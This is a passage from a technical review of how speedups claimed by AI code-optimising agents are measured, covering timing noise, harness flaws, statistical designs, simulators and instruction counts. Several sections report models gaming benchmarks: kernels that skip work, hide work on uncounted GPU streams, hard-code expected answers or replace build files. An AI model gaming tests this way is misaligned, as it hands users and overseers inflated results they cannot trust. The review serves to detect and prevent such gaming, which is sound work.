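Gallego also proves a limit on how far a search can overfit its test configurations. Suppose the harness draws *N* configurations at random, scores have a range of *B*, and the search receives *k* bits of feedback. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's average score on the tests exceeds its true average by more than

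$$B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

Ten rounds that report only whether each candidate beat the incumbent give ten bits of information. With three configurations and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.33*B*, which is useless because it exceeds the whole range of scores. Lowering it to 0.1*B* would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the harness reports full numerical scores, as Gallego's does. These are worst-case figures, but they show why good scores on three configurations guarantee so little. A held-out test avoids the problem as long as its result is never fed back into the search.

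Whether fitting is a fault depends on what the user needs. A company that only runs degree 2 would be right to install the kernel with the fast degree-2 branch. But Gallego's task descriptions required general behavior, so the failures are faults in those tasks.

### Other inputs and other GPUs

The values in the test data can matter as much as the sizes. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5.5 kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's test inputs for this task contained no negative numbers, so the kernel checked for the expected array shape and returned the input unchanged. It passed with a reported speedup of 374, and re-timing it on the same inputs would not have exposed the problem. *KernelBench-Verified* adds hidden correctness tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1. On single-operation tasks, excluding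 the kernels that failed these tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

CUDA-L1's results on other machines are more encouraging. Li and colleagues trained it on Nvidia's A100 GPU, where its kernels had a median speedup of 1.42 over the 250 KernelBench tasks. On four other Nvidia GPUs, the same kernels had median speedups of 1.18 to 1.34, and on one of them, the H100, the mean speedup was higher than on the A100. Lucky measurements on the A100 would not carry over to four other chips, so much of the typical gain must be real. The lower medians may partly reflect tuning to the A100, but the baselines also run differently on each chip. The medians don't show which individual kernels kept their gains.

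### Faulty timers and slow baselines

The largest false speedups come from flaws in the timing harness. GPU programs can divide their work among several queues, called streams, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. Early in CUDA-L1's training, 82 of 250 generated programs moved work to other streams and so appeared to finish before they had. Li and colleagues report an overall apparent speedup of 18x. Timing these programs again would have given the same false results, because the timer missed the same work every time. The fix was to make the harness wait for every stream to finish before stopping the timer.

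The trained system's final mean speedup of 3.12 comes from later programs than the earlier figure of 18, so the drop is not a re-measurement of the same programs. Li and colleagues also describe a trick, discovered by GitHub users, in which a program returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read the answer, after the timing had ended. Even with long timing runs, the researchers occasionally saw large false speedups, which they attributed to disturbances on the GPU. This is direct evidence that lucky measurements occur in such systems, but they don't say how often.

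Agents can take similar shortcuts when they optimize programs for ordinary processors. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 12 deliberately slow C programs. An expert examined speedups that looked too good and identified seven shortcuts. Several programs produced the expected answers without doing the work, and other shortcuts involved skipping required steps, altering the output or replacing a file in the build. Recorded speedups for these cases include 107.9×, 110× and 492.8×.

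Cui and colleagues discarded one of the seven results and re-evaluated the other six under stricter task rules, which gave speedups between 1.0 and 13.1. The original and final figures describe different solutions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much of any one speedup was false, but it does show that the raw scores were unusable for ranking agents. The shortcuts fall under two rows of the table above. New inputs would expose a program that hard-codes the expected answers, but catching altered output requires a better harness.

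Another part of the study shows how unreliable a single agent run can be. On one data-processing task, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached a speedup of 23.2 in the main comparison, but only 1.65 and 2.39 in two later runs started afresh. Timing noise can hardly produce a tenfold gap, so the agent must have written very different programs. Re-timing the first program would not reveal this variation, because that program may really be 23 times as fast. Cui and colleagues warn that their results come from single runs and are imprecise.

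A harness can overstate speedups even when the candidate program doesn't exploit it. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply ordinary 32-bit numbers much faster at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch users can switch this on with one line of code. KernelBench's baseline left it off. For tasks that chain several operations, Zhang and colleagues found that switching it on reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88. Over the whole benchmark, the faster baseline and the hidden tests together lowered its average from 1.43 to 0.88, so a typical kernel was slower than PyTorch. These figures still include a small advantage from luck because they use the fastest correct kernel out of five samples.

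A simple calculation can catch the most extreme timer faults. The Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so no correct kernel that does all the work can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. A measured time of 0.05 milliseconds would prove that something is wrong. The check can't detect a lucky gain of 3% in a kernel that takes 0.3 milliseconds.

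### Tasks that are too short or too easy

Some benchmark tasks make false speedups likely whatever the agent does. The Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of KernelBench's simpler tasks ran for only microseconds, so the time needed to launch the kernel could make up most of the measured time. The larger inputs in version 0.1 were meant to make these tasks take 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100.

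Launch overhead can understate or overstate a speedup. If each launch adds 5 microseconds, a kernel that cuts the work from 8 microseconds to 4 is twice as fast, but the harness measures 13 and 9 and reports a speedup of 1.44. If a candidate instead merges two launches into one without changing the 8 microseconds of work, the time falls from 18 to 13, a speedup of 1.38. On a 5-millisecond task, the same change would save only 0.1%. Longer tasks correct both distortions and also reduce the effect of lucky measurements.

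Other tasks were unsuitable for reasons unrelated to timing. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, removed 45 of KernelBench's 250 main tasks (the Scaling Intelligence Lab reports 43). Some had outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. Others had outputs that hardly depended on the input, so a program could store the answer and skip the calculation. The Lab later repaired many such tasks and replaced only those it could not fix. Removing or repairing these tasks prevents programs from gaining false speedups by skipping work, but it does not reduce timing noise.

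METR also dropped 17 solutions that used extra streams, because its harness could not time them properly. It dropped another solution with an implausible speed, which had apparently benefited from the same kind of reused-memory flaw that Kevin's developers found in KernelBench.

Lucky measurements could inflate METR's speedups. For most models, its agent made 300 attempts at each task and kept the fastest, and METR set the speedup to 1 if every attempt was slower than the reference. Timing errors could therefore raise a task's speedup above 1 but never lower it below 1. METR counted a task as improved only if the speedup was above 2%, since smaller gains might be noise.

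Whether 2% is enough depends on how steady the timings were. Suppose all 300 programs are as fast as the reference, and the harness has timed the reference accurately. With 1% noise in each candidate's time, at least one would almost certainly appear more than 2% faster. With 0.5% noise, this would happen on only about one task in 100. Most of METR's gains were much larger than 2%, and luck of a few percent cannot explain the average speedup of 1.81 that its agent achieved with o3-mini.

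## Measurement designs that limit selection for luck

Whether a measured gain of 2 or 3% means anything depends on how much the times vary, so a harness has to estimate that variation along with the gain. Suppose it launches a baseline and a candidate ten times each. The times of each program have a standard deviation of 2%, and the candidate is 2.5% faster on average. Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout recommend a confidence interval for the difference between the averages in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (2007):

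$$\bar{y}_0-\bar{y}_1 \;\pm\; t\sqrt{\frac{s_0^2}{n_0}+\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$, *s* and *n* are each program's average, standard deviation and number of readings, and *t* is 2.1 for a 95% interval with this many readings. The interval runs from 0.6 to 4.4%, so the candidate is probably faster, but by an uncertain amount. A common shortcut is to check whether separate intervals around the two programs' averages overlap. They do here, so the shortcut would miss the gain.

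The formula requires independent readings, but iterations inside one launch of a Java program share the same compiled code. Georges and colleagues therefore treat the average of each launch's iterations as one reading. Ten launches of 30 iterations each give ten readings, not 300.

They tested how much the choice of method matters by comparing five garbage collectors on 14 Java programs, with 21 memory sizes and three kinds of machine. Their reference method used intervals from 30 launches. In up to 16% of start-up time comparisons, simpler methods, such as taking the best of several launches, showed a difference that the intervals could not distinguish from noise. Some of these methods ranked the two collectors in the wrong order in more than 3% of comparisons. On one database program, a collector looked clearly faster than a rival because one of its 30 launches was unusually fast. Means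 and medians became more accurate with more launches, but the best reading did not. The test somewhat favors the mean, because the reference method also compares means.

The number of launches needed varied widely. For some combinations of program and collector, fewer than ten launches gave an interval about 1% wide, while for another the interval was still over 3% wide after 30. Georges and colleagues wrote a tool that keeps launching the program until the interval is narrow enough or it reaches a limit on the number of runs.

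### Dividing repeats among builds, launches and iterations

A harness can repeat a measurement by running another iteration, launching the program again or building it again. A new build takes the most time, but it is the only option that samples a new code layout. In *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time* (2013), Kalibera and Jones show how to divide the available time among these levels and argue that repetition is most useful where most of the variation arises.

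Suppose the harness makes $n_B$ builds, launches each build $n_L$ times and runs $n_I$ iterations per launch. If the errors at each level are independent, the variance of the overall average is

$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_L^2}{n_B n_L}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n_B n_L n_I}$$

where $\sigma_B$, $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_I$ are the standard deviations that builds, launches and iterations contribute. More iterations shrink only the last term. If a build takes time $c_B$, a launch $c_L$ and an iteration $c_I$, the most precise result for a given total time comes from

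$$n_L=\frac{\sigma_L}{\sigma_B}\sqrt{\frac{c_B}{c_L}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_I=\frac{\sigma_I}{\sigma_L}\sqrt{\frac{c_L}{c_I}}$$

and the remaining time determines the number of builds.

For example, suppose a build takes 64 seconds, a launch 4 seconds and an iteration 1 second. Builds and launches each contribute a standard deviation of 1%, and iterations contribute 2%. The formulas give four launches per build and four iterations per launch, which take 96 seconds per build. Ten builds take 16 minutes and give a standard error of 0.39%. If the harness spent the same 16 minutes on one launch of one build, it could run 892 iterations, but the standard error would be 1.4%. A calculation that treated those iterations as independent would give 0.07%. Making a new build for every timing is also inefficient, because building takes up most of the time. Only 13 timings fit in the 16 minutes, and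 the standard error is 0.68%.

These formulas need estimates of the three standard deviations, which come from a pilot experiment. Kalibera and Jones consider the pilot worthwhile because research groups often run the same benchmarks on the same machines for years. An agent's candidates change constantly, so a pilot on the baseline gives only rough estimates for them. The libkalibera package implements the method, and kvakil.me's *Using libkalibera for benchmark analysis* (2022) is an unofficial guide to the package.

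A pilot can also show that extra builds are unnecessary. Kalibera and Jones repeated the link-order experiments of Mytkowicz and colleagues and confirmed the effect on the small inputs used in the original study, but found it was very small on the full-size inputs of the same benchmark suite.

They also advise against relying on significance tests alone, because with enough readings even a trivial difference of 0.01% becomes statistically significant. They recommend reporting the size of the change with its confidence interval, for example a gain of 5.5% ± 2.5%. Their longer report, *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020), describes this approach. In their survey of publications from 2011, 71 of the 90 papers that measured execution time gave no indication of how much the times varied.

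### Cancelling errors that two programs share

More launches don't help if the machine stays in an unusual state. If a server room is cold all week, every program may run 4% faster than it will in summer, and the experimenter can't tell this from the timings. Melis argues that such hidden states make a program's absolute run time almost impossible to estimate reliably. An average over many runs is correct only if the machine goes through the same mix of states during the test as in ordinary use. The experimenter can rarely check this, since these states include chip temperature, the contents of caches and the activity of other programs.

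Choosing the faster of two programs requires knowing only the difference between their run times. Melis assumes that at any moment, the machine's state adds the same disturbance to the log run time of both programs. The measured difference in log run time is then the true difference plus an error, which is the average disturbance during one program's runs minus the average during the other's. The order of the runs determines the size of this error.

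Suppose a warming chip adds a delay that rises steadily from 0 to 4% over 40 runs. If the harness runs the candidate 20 times and then the baseline 20 times, the average delay is 1% for the candidate and 3% for the baseline, so the candidate appears 2% faster than it is. Shuffling the 40 runs removes this bias and leaves a random error of about 0.4%. Running the programs in 20 pairs, in random order within each pair, reduces the error to about 0.02%, because the delay hardly changes between neighboring runs.

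Pairs are an example of blocking, which means giving every program the same number of runs within each short stretch of the experiment. If single runs have standard deviation σ and the two errors in a pair have correlation ρ, the difference within a pair has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With 3% noise in each timing, a correlation of 0.9 between the baseline and candidate timings reduces the standard deviation of one paired difference from 4.2% to 1.3%. Timing a fresh baseline beside each candidate improves the ranking only when this correlation is above 0.5.

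Small blocks can bias the comparison, and extra runs do not remove the bias. Suppose the candidate heats the chip enough to slow the next run by 4%. With pairs in random order, three quarters of the baseline's runs come directly after a candidate run, but only a quarter of the candidate's runs do. The baseline slows by 3% on average and the candidate by 1%, so the candidate gets a false advantage of 2% however many pairs the harness runs. With strict alternation, the false advantage is 4%. A model could learn to exploit this in training, because its code affects how hot the chip gets or what remains in the cache.

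Tossing a coin before every run to decide which program goes next removes this bias, because each program then follows the candidate half the time. Melis proves that the error from shared disturbances then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ runs, even if each disturbance depends on everything that ran before. This works because the machine's state can depend on past tosses but not on the next one. Shuffling all the runs once, or shuffling within blocks that keep growing, also works in the long run.

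In the worst case, choosing the program for each run by coin toss takes 60 runs, about 30 of each program, to keep the error below half the largest possible disturbance with 90% confidence. If disturbances can reach 4%, the error stays below 2%. Getting it below 1% takes about 240 runs, and below 0.5% about 960. A single shuffle needs more runs in this worst case, because the next program becomes easier to predict as the list runs out. Disturbances on real machines are not chosen to mislead a benchmark, so ordinary errors should be smaller. Melis calculated these figures for hypothetical worst-case noise and did not test the designs on real programs.

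### A rule that allows no winner

Melis also gives a rule for deciding when one of *F* programs has won. The harness declares a winner only if that program's lead over every rival is larger than noise would plausibly produce. To be right with overall confidence γ, it requires each comparison to reach a confidence of

$$1-\frac{1-\gamma}{F-1}$$

If no program meets this standard, the harness declares no winner, and a search loop would keep its current best program. For 95% overall confidence, each comparison must reach 95% confidence when there are two programs and 99.95% when there are 100. The harness only has to identify the faster program, not measure the difference, so it can use one-sided confidence intervals, which require fewer runs. If two programs are equally fast, the rule still declares one of them the winner up to 10% of the time, and more runs do not lower that limit.

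The rule depends on the machine's state affecting all the programs equally. This is a reasonable assumption for an incumbent and a lightly edited copy, but less reasonable if the edit replaces arithmetic with memory traffic, because a low clock speed or a competing workload will then slow one program more than the other. In the GPU-sharing experiment by Feng and colleagues, the load reversed six of ten rankings. Melis notes that even unlimited data can't separate such an effect from a real difference in speed. The harness has to control whatever affects the programs unequally or vary it at random, as layout randomization does for memory addresses.

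Melis suggests comparing each new version of a program only with the previous one and adding up the differences. The sum is correct on average if it includes every version, although its noise grows with the number of comparisons. But a search loop adds up only the differences that favored the candidate, so its total is biased no matter how well it randomizes the order of runs.

### CUDA-L1's half hour per candidate

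CUDA-L1 uses an unusually thorough timing protocol. Li and colleagues found that timings of identical code varied enough to make training unstable, so they time each candidate for 30 minutes on a dedicated GPU. Sharing a GPU made the times much more variable, even when its load looked low. In each round, the harness runs the reference program and the candidate in random order and divides one time by the other. Half an hour allows tens of thousands to a million rounds, depending on the kernel.

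The harness then sorts the speedups into seven buckets and averages each one. If the variance between the averages is above 0.005, it discards the whole evaluation. Otherwise the score is the median of the seven averages, rounded toward 1. Because the score is based on a median, one disturbed bucket has little effect on it.

The variance limit is fairly loose for small gains. A variance of 0.005 is a standard deviation of about 0.07, so near a speedup of 1 the bucket averages can differ by around 7% and still pass. Their median would then have a standard error of about 3%. Given the number of rounds, most evaluations must be much steadier than that. For a kernel ten times as fast as its reference, the same limit allows a spread of only 0.7%. The check can detect drift only if each bucket covers a different part of the half hour, and Li and colleagues do not specify whether it does.

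Randomizing the order within each pair cancels the advantage of running second, when the GPU and its caches are already warm. But because each block has only two runs, the bias described above can remain even after a million rounds if the programs have different after-effects.

As a last safeguard, the harness measures unusually large speedups again on another GPU of the same type, and accepts the original result if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This should catch a false reading of 40, but small false gains never trigger the check. It would almost never run in a mature program, where most real improvements are small too. Remeasuring a random sample of the ordinary gains on another GPU would at least show how often they are false.

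For the published results, the harness ran each kernel and its reference for 20 minutes in random order, averaged the speedups and counted only those above 1.01 as improvements. This second evaluation removes much of the luck that helped a kernel win during training.

Timing each candidate for half an hour is practical when a model writes a few hundred kernels for a task, since 100 candidates take 50 GPU-hours. But the 25,600 evaluations in the TTT-Discover search would take 12,800 GPU-hours.

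### One thousand runs for 100 candidates

With many candidates, giving each the same number of runs wastes time on programs that are clearly slow. Successive halving runs every candidate a few times, drops the slower half, gives the survivors more runs, and repeats. Racing drops each candidate as soon as its timings show that it is slower than the leader. The harness then has to account for these repeated checks, since each one is another chance for unlucky timings to eliminate a good program.

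Take the earlier example of 100 candidates with real differences of 1% and noise of 3% per run, and suppose the average candidate is as fast as the original program. The harness is limited to 1,000 runs. It sets aside 100 for a final check and uses the other 900 to choose a winner.

With nine runs of each of the 100 candidates, the winner again appears 3.5% faster than the original but is really 1.8% faster on average. The harness can instead run each candidate four times, keep the 20 with the best times, and run those 25 more times each. This also takes 900 runs, but the winner appears 2.8% faster and is really about 2.1% faster. The fastest of the 100 candidates is about 2.5% faster than the original, so no plan could find a winner much faster than that.

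The first cut removes the truly fastest candidate about a quarter of the time, but the loss is small because one nearly as fast usually survives. Keeping only five candidates after four runs each would be much riskier.

A more refined method, optimal computing budget allocation, adjusts the number of runs for each candidate. To make choosing the wrong winner as unlikely as possible, it gives candidate *i* a number of runs approximately proportional to

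$$\left(\frac{s_i}{\delta_i}\right)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the candidate's noise and $\delta_i$ its distance behind the leader, and it calculates the leader's own share separately. A candidate 1% behind gets nine times as many runs as one 3% behind, and a candidate with twice the noise gets four times as many. The true distances are unknown, so the harness has to estimate them from early readings and update them. It should also give every candidate a minimum number of runs, or a good program with an unlucky start may never get another chance.

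In each round, the harness should run the surviving candidates in random order, so that drift doesn't favor those it times first. It usually doesn't need to run a fresh baseline beside every candidate. A block with one run of the baseline and one of each of 20 candidates takes 21 runs, compared with 40 if each candidate is paired with its own baseline run, and all the programs in the block share roughly the same conditions.

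### Strict thresholds and fresh measurements

A harness could also use a stricter test to guard against lucky passes. If 100 useless edits each have a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 99%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests, so each useless edit has only a 0.05% chance of passing. With nine runs per candidate and a very precise baseline, this raises the required gain from 1.6% to 3.3%.

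At that threshold, an edit with a real gain of 2% passes only about 10% of the time, and its measured gain averages 3.8% when it does. The correction limits how often luck produces a false winner, but it makes the exaggeration worse for the real improvements that pass. Georges and colleagues use the Tukey test, which is designed for comparing every pair of alternatives and assumes that all the programs are equally noisy. That is often untrue of an agent's candidates. If a search will keep many edits, it can instead limit the expected share of false improvements among the edits it accepts, which rejects fewer real gains.

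A confirmation run is usually a better use of the remaining time. The harness stops searching, picks one winner and measures it again, ignoring all earlier readings. In the example, the last 100 runs are split evenly between the winner and the original program, which gives an estimate of the gain with a standard error of 0.6%. Because none of these runs helped to choose the winner, the estimate averages the true 2.1% instead of the 2.8% seen during the search. A single test needs no correction, so the winner has to show a gain of only 1.0% to pass. A winner with a real gain of 2% would pass about 95% of the time.

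Unlike shrinkage, a confirmation run needs no estimate of how much the candidates really differ. But new runs in the same setup keep any measurement bias. The 50 runs are more informative if the harness spreads them over several new builds and machines and uses inputs that the search never timed.

### When the search reuses its confirmation runs

A confirmation run works because it does not influence the choice of winner. This no longer holds if the agent keeps searching after a failed run and the harness tests a new winner every hour. If 20 winners are tested and none is really faster, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 64%. Lowering each test's false positive rate to 0.25% keeps the overall chance of a false pass below 5%, but raises the gain required to pass from 1.0% to 1.7%.

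Confirming ten finalists and then choosing the one with the best confirmation result is also a mistake, because this turns the confirmation result into a selection score. If the finalists are equally fast, the winner's gain will look about 0.9% too large, so the winner will need another fresh measurement.

Selection for luck is a more severe problem in accuracy tests for language models, because running a program again produces new noise, while a fixed set of test questions contains the same lucky questions every time. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* presents SIREN, a method for reporting results after a search over prompts or small programs. The researchers freeze a shortlist of candidates and take a set of questions that the search did not use. They divide the questions at random into two halves, use one half to give each candidate a weight, and evaluate the weighted mixture on the other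 half. They do this ten times and average the results.

In tests with 11 models on mathematics and law questions, the winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a common reference, depending on the subject and the search method, while SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of it. Little of the winner's gap comes from luck. When the researchers compared each method with the true performance of what it would deploy, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

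SIREN weights each shortlisted candidate in proportion to the exponential of its accuracy, so a candidate with 40% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. Its estimate is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and the common reference follows the same rule. But an engineer who plans to install one program needs that program's own speed, which a confirmation run measures directly.

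Splitting the data can help when there is no time for new runs. With ten readings of each of the 100 candidates, a harness could choose a winner from five readings of each, evaluate it on its other five, and average the results over many random splits. In the earlier example, this would estimate a gain of 1.5%. The winner chosen from all ten readings has an average true gain of 1.8%, so the estimate is slightly low, but it is much closer than that winner's apparent gain of 3.5%. Splitting doesn't remove measurement bias, because all the readings come from one setup.

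SIREN's mathematical guarantees hold only for a frozen shortlist, and the paper leaves open-ended search to future work. An agent that writes new candidates after seeing each confirmation result has no such shortlist, and it can gradually fit its programs to the confirmation machine and inputs even when the timing runs are new. Gallego's limit implies that reporting only whether a candidate passed slows this down, but the harness should still measure the final speedup on inputs and machines whose results the agent never sees.

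### What each method costs

| Method | Extra cost | Error it reduces | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More iterations in one launch | Lowest | Brief interruptions | Effects of the launch, build and machine |
| New launches and builds | Start-up and compile time | Differences in compiled code and layout | Effects of the machine and inputs |
| Random order with a baseline | One to two times as many runs | Drift and shared slowdowns | Disturbances that affect programs unequally |
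| Dropping slow candidates early | None | Bad choices caused by noise | Some exaggeration of the winner's gain |
| Correction for many comparisons | No runs, but many missed gains | False winners | Exaggerated gains and measurement bias |
| Confirmation run in the same setup | About 100 runs per winner in the example | Luck in the reported gain | Measurement bias |
| Confirmation run in new setups | The same runs, plus builds and machines | Luck and much of the measurement bias | Faults in the harness |

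Reinforcement learning has no single winner to confirm, since every sampled program affects the model's weights. The harness instead has to decide how many times to run each program before the model writes the next one. The reasoning about builds and launches applies here too. If programs differ by a standard deviation *t*, timing noise is *s*, writing and compiling a program takes time $c_w$, and one timing run takes $c_r$, the most efficient number of runs is roughly

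$$\frac{s}{t}\sqrt{\frac{c_w}{c_r}}$$

With 3% timing noise and real differences of 1%, a program that takes 30 seconds to write and 0.3 seconds to time is worth timing about 30 times. Timing it once would save only about 9 of the 39 seconds and make the reward much noisier. If each run took 30 seconds, about three runs would be enough.

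## Simulators and instruction counts in place of a clock

Two kinds of score barely change between runs, which largely removes the need for thirty timings per program. A simulator calculates how long a program would take on a processor described in software, and a hardware counter records how many instructions the program executes. Chip temperature and other users' jobs hardly affect either score, so a harness can score many candidates at once on busy servers. These scores nearly eliminate the noise ε, but they leave much of the bias *b* and add a new source of it, because neither measures the time that users wait.

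### Identical programs with different speeds

The use of simulators to score code models goes back to a dataset called PIE (performance-improving edits). In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) collected about 77,000 training pairs, each made up of a slower and a faster C++ program that one contestant wrote for the same programming-contest problem. The contest data included run times, but they were inconsistent. The same template code ran 2.44 times as fast in one submission as in another.

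They then used Hyperfine, a popular timing tool, to time 500 pairs of identical programs on real hardware. The mean speedup was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. Because the 1.91 describes the top 5%, some errors were probably larger, though later papers sometimes quote it as the largest difference.

Noise alone doesn't easily explain the mean of 1.12. If the harness treated both copies alike, a speedup of any size would be as likely as the matching slowdown. With a standard deviation of 0.36, the mean ratio could be at most $\sqrt{1+0.36^2}$, or about 1.06, give or take a sampling error of 0.02. Either something such as the order of the runs consistently favored one copy, or the calculation counted slowdowns as 1, as in the paper's main results.

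Shypula and colleagues measured all their programs again in gem5, a processor simulator, which took more than 42.8 million simulations. A deterministic program gets the same gem5 time on every run, so picking the fastest of several candidates no longer favors lucky readings. In simulated time, their best model reached a mean speedup of 6.86 when they kept the fastest of eight attempts per task, compared with 3.66 for the human edits.

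### What gem5 models and what it costs

gem5 simulates a computer event by event. Pai, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reproducible and Standardized Computer Architecture Simulation with gem5*, describe a range of processor models, from simple ones that execute instructions in order to complex ones that reorder them, along with caches and memory. gem5 can also run a complete operating system. PIE uses a configuration that imitates Intel's Skylake processors.

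According to *parti-gem5* (2023), gem5's basic processor model executes one instruction after another with a fixed delay, which ignores much of what makes real programs slow. Simpler models don't always run faster. In *Understanding Simulated Architecture via gem5 Call-Stack Profiling* (2026), the detailed out-of-order model ran faster than a simpler timing model in 15 of 28 cases.

Simulation is slow. One scientific benchmark that Pai and colleagues ran on a simulated x86 processor took 1,290 seconds to simulate 0.18 seconds of run time, a slowdown of about 7,200 times. Another took more than 14 hours to simulate 8.26 seconds, a slowdown of about 6,400 times. At a slowdown of 7,000 times, PIE's two-minute limit would cut off any program that runs for more than about 17 milliseconds. Seventeen milliseconds is enough for contest problems with modest inputs, but not for a database or a web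 server under load.

In the time one simulation takes, a harness could run the real program 7,000 times. If each run had independent noise of 3%, the average of those runs would have a standard error of 0.04%. Real timing errors are not fully independent, and timing needs a quiet machine, while simulations can run on a busy one. Still, a team with a spare machine gains little by simulating only to remove noise.

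### Counting instructions

Counting instructions takes much less compute than simulation, because the processor's built-in counters work while the program runs at about its normal speed. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) use instruction counts in *COFFE*, a benchmark of 756 coding problems. To check the measure, they ran each reference solution 12 times and dropped the highest and lowest readings. The remaining run times had a coefficient of variation between 2.37 and 5.65%, depending on the source of the problems, compared with 0.003 to 0.005% for instruction counts. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with 12% for run time and 0.03% for instruction counts.

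Peng and colleagues justify the measure with a textbook formula:

$$\text{CPU time} = \text{instructions} \times \text{cycles per instruction} \times \text{time per cycle}$$

They say that only the number of instructions depends on the program, and that the other two factors depend on the machine. But cycles per instruction also depend on the program, because a program that often waits for memory uses more cycles for the same number of instructions.

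Suppose a candidate looks up results in a large table instead of calculating them. The processor runs at 3 GHz, executes two instructions per cycle when it isn't waiting, and waits 200 cycles whenever data is missing from its caches.

| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions | 10 million | 8 million |
| Cycles spent executing them | 5 million | 4 million |
| Cache misses | 5,000 | 25,000 |
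| Cycles spent waiting | 1 million | 5 million |
| Run time | 2 ms | 3 ms |

The instruction counts suggest a speedup of 1.25, but the actual speedup is 0.67.

In the *COFFE* data, Peng and colleagues found correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between instruction count and run time, which they take as confirmation of the formula. But they calculated these across reference solutions to many different problems, some of which do far more work than others. A correlation of 0.96 still leaves a typical prediction error of $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}$, or 28%, of the spread in run times. The result is good evidence that instruction counts can separate a slow algorithm from a fast one, but it is little help in judging two versions of one program whose speeds differ by 3%.

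### How well simulated speedups match real ones

A correctly configured simulator with a good cache model would avoid the mistake in the table. If its memory latency were set below 50 cycles instead of at 200, it would also rank the slower candidate as faster. *ShadowBinding* (2025), a study of processor security features, points out that gem5 users can freely change settings such as memory latency, and that published gem5 results for these features vary greatly.

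*parti-gem5* cites a comparison with real ARM chips in which the out-of-order model's run times were off by 2 to 16%, averaging 8%. The part of this error that the original and edited programs share cancels when their run times are divided to get a speedup, so only the change in error caused by the agent's edit affects the result.

*Bridging Simulation and Silicon* (2025) compared another simulator, FireSim, with real boards. A molecular simulation program took 13, 8 and 4 seconds on one board with one, two and four processes, and 55, 28 and 15 seconds in FireSim. The simulated times were about four times too long, but the speedup from using four processes was fairly close, at 3.7 in simulation and 3.3 on the board. On a second board, one test gave a speedup of about 4 on the hardware and only 1.9 in simulation. The times are in whole seconds, so the ratios are rough, but rounding can't explain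 the gap on the second board. These speedups came from running more processes, so they are only indirect evidence about code edits, whose effects might be easier or harder to predict.

Faster simulators may add further errors. *Scaling Architectural Simulation to Giga Instructions Per Second* (2026) presents one and measures its accuracy against gem5, so the reported errors don't include gem5's own. When the simulator's developers tried to reproduce Prophet, a related system, the predicted execution times were off by up to 80%.

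### Bias that repeats exactly

Simulated times also keep some of the bias found on real machines. Mytkowicz and colleagues found link-order effects in the m5 simulator, a predecessor of gem5. A candidate with a lucky memory layout can therefore get the same misleadingly fast time in every simulation of that build. Instruction counts avoid most of this problem, since moving code in memory hardly changes how many instructions run.

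Other parts of the setup do affect the counts. Pai and colleagues found that the number of instructions in simulated benchmarks changed by 0.2 to 1.3% depending on whether the simulated Linux system booted with systemd, the software that starts its background services. Even the smallest of these changes is 40 times the largest spread between repeated counts in *COFFE*.

Selection favors candidates whose speed the simulator overestimates, just as it favors candidates with lucky timings, and running the simulator again doesn't reduce this error. One simulation is as useful as one real timing with 3% noise if the simulator's error varies by 3% between candidates, and as useful as nine such timings if it varies by 1%.

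### Training on a repeatable score

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, trained a Qwen model with a reward based on instruction counts. The slowest correct program in a group earns 1. As long as the group's highest count is less than about 2.7 times its lowest, a correct program with *N* instructions earns

$$R = 1 + \ln\frac{N_{\max}}{N}$$

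where $N_{\max}$ is the highest count among the correct programs. For groups with a wider range, the formula is scaled down so that the best program earns 2. Saving 1% of the instructions therefore adds only about 0.01 to the reward.

Efficiency rose faster with GRPO than with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, but GRPO lost correctness later in training. The researchers suggest that GRPO's normalization magnifies both small improvements and errors. A repeatable score can make this worse. If one way of writing a loop always executes three fewer instructions than another, it scores better every time. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation then turns that small difference into a strong and lasting preference, whereas clock jitter would tend to average out.

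Their final two-stage method raised the model's efficiency score from 77.6 to 88.8 on EvalPerf, a benchmark that uses hardware counters, but only from 74.8 to 79.0 on Mercury, which uses run time. Some of the gain in instruction counts may not have reduced run time. The comparison is weak because the benchmarks have different tasks and scales. The share of Mercury tasks the model solved also rose from 77.2% to 90.8%, so the difference in Mercury scores doesn't reflect speed alone. Chambon and colleagues object that instruction counts are further removed from run time, and chose to improve the timing itself.

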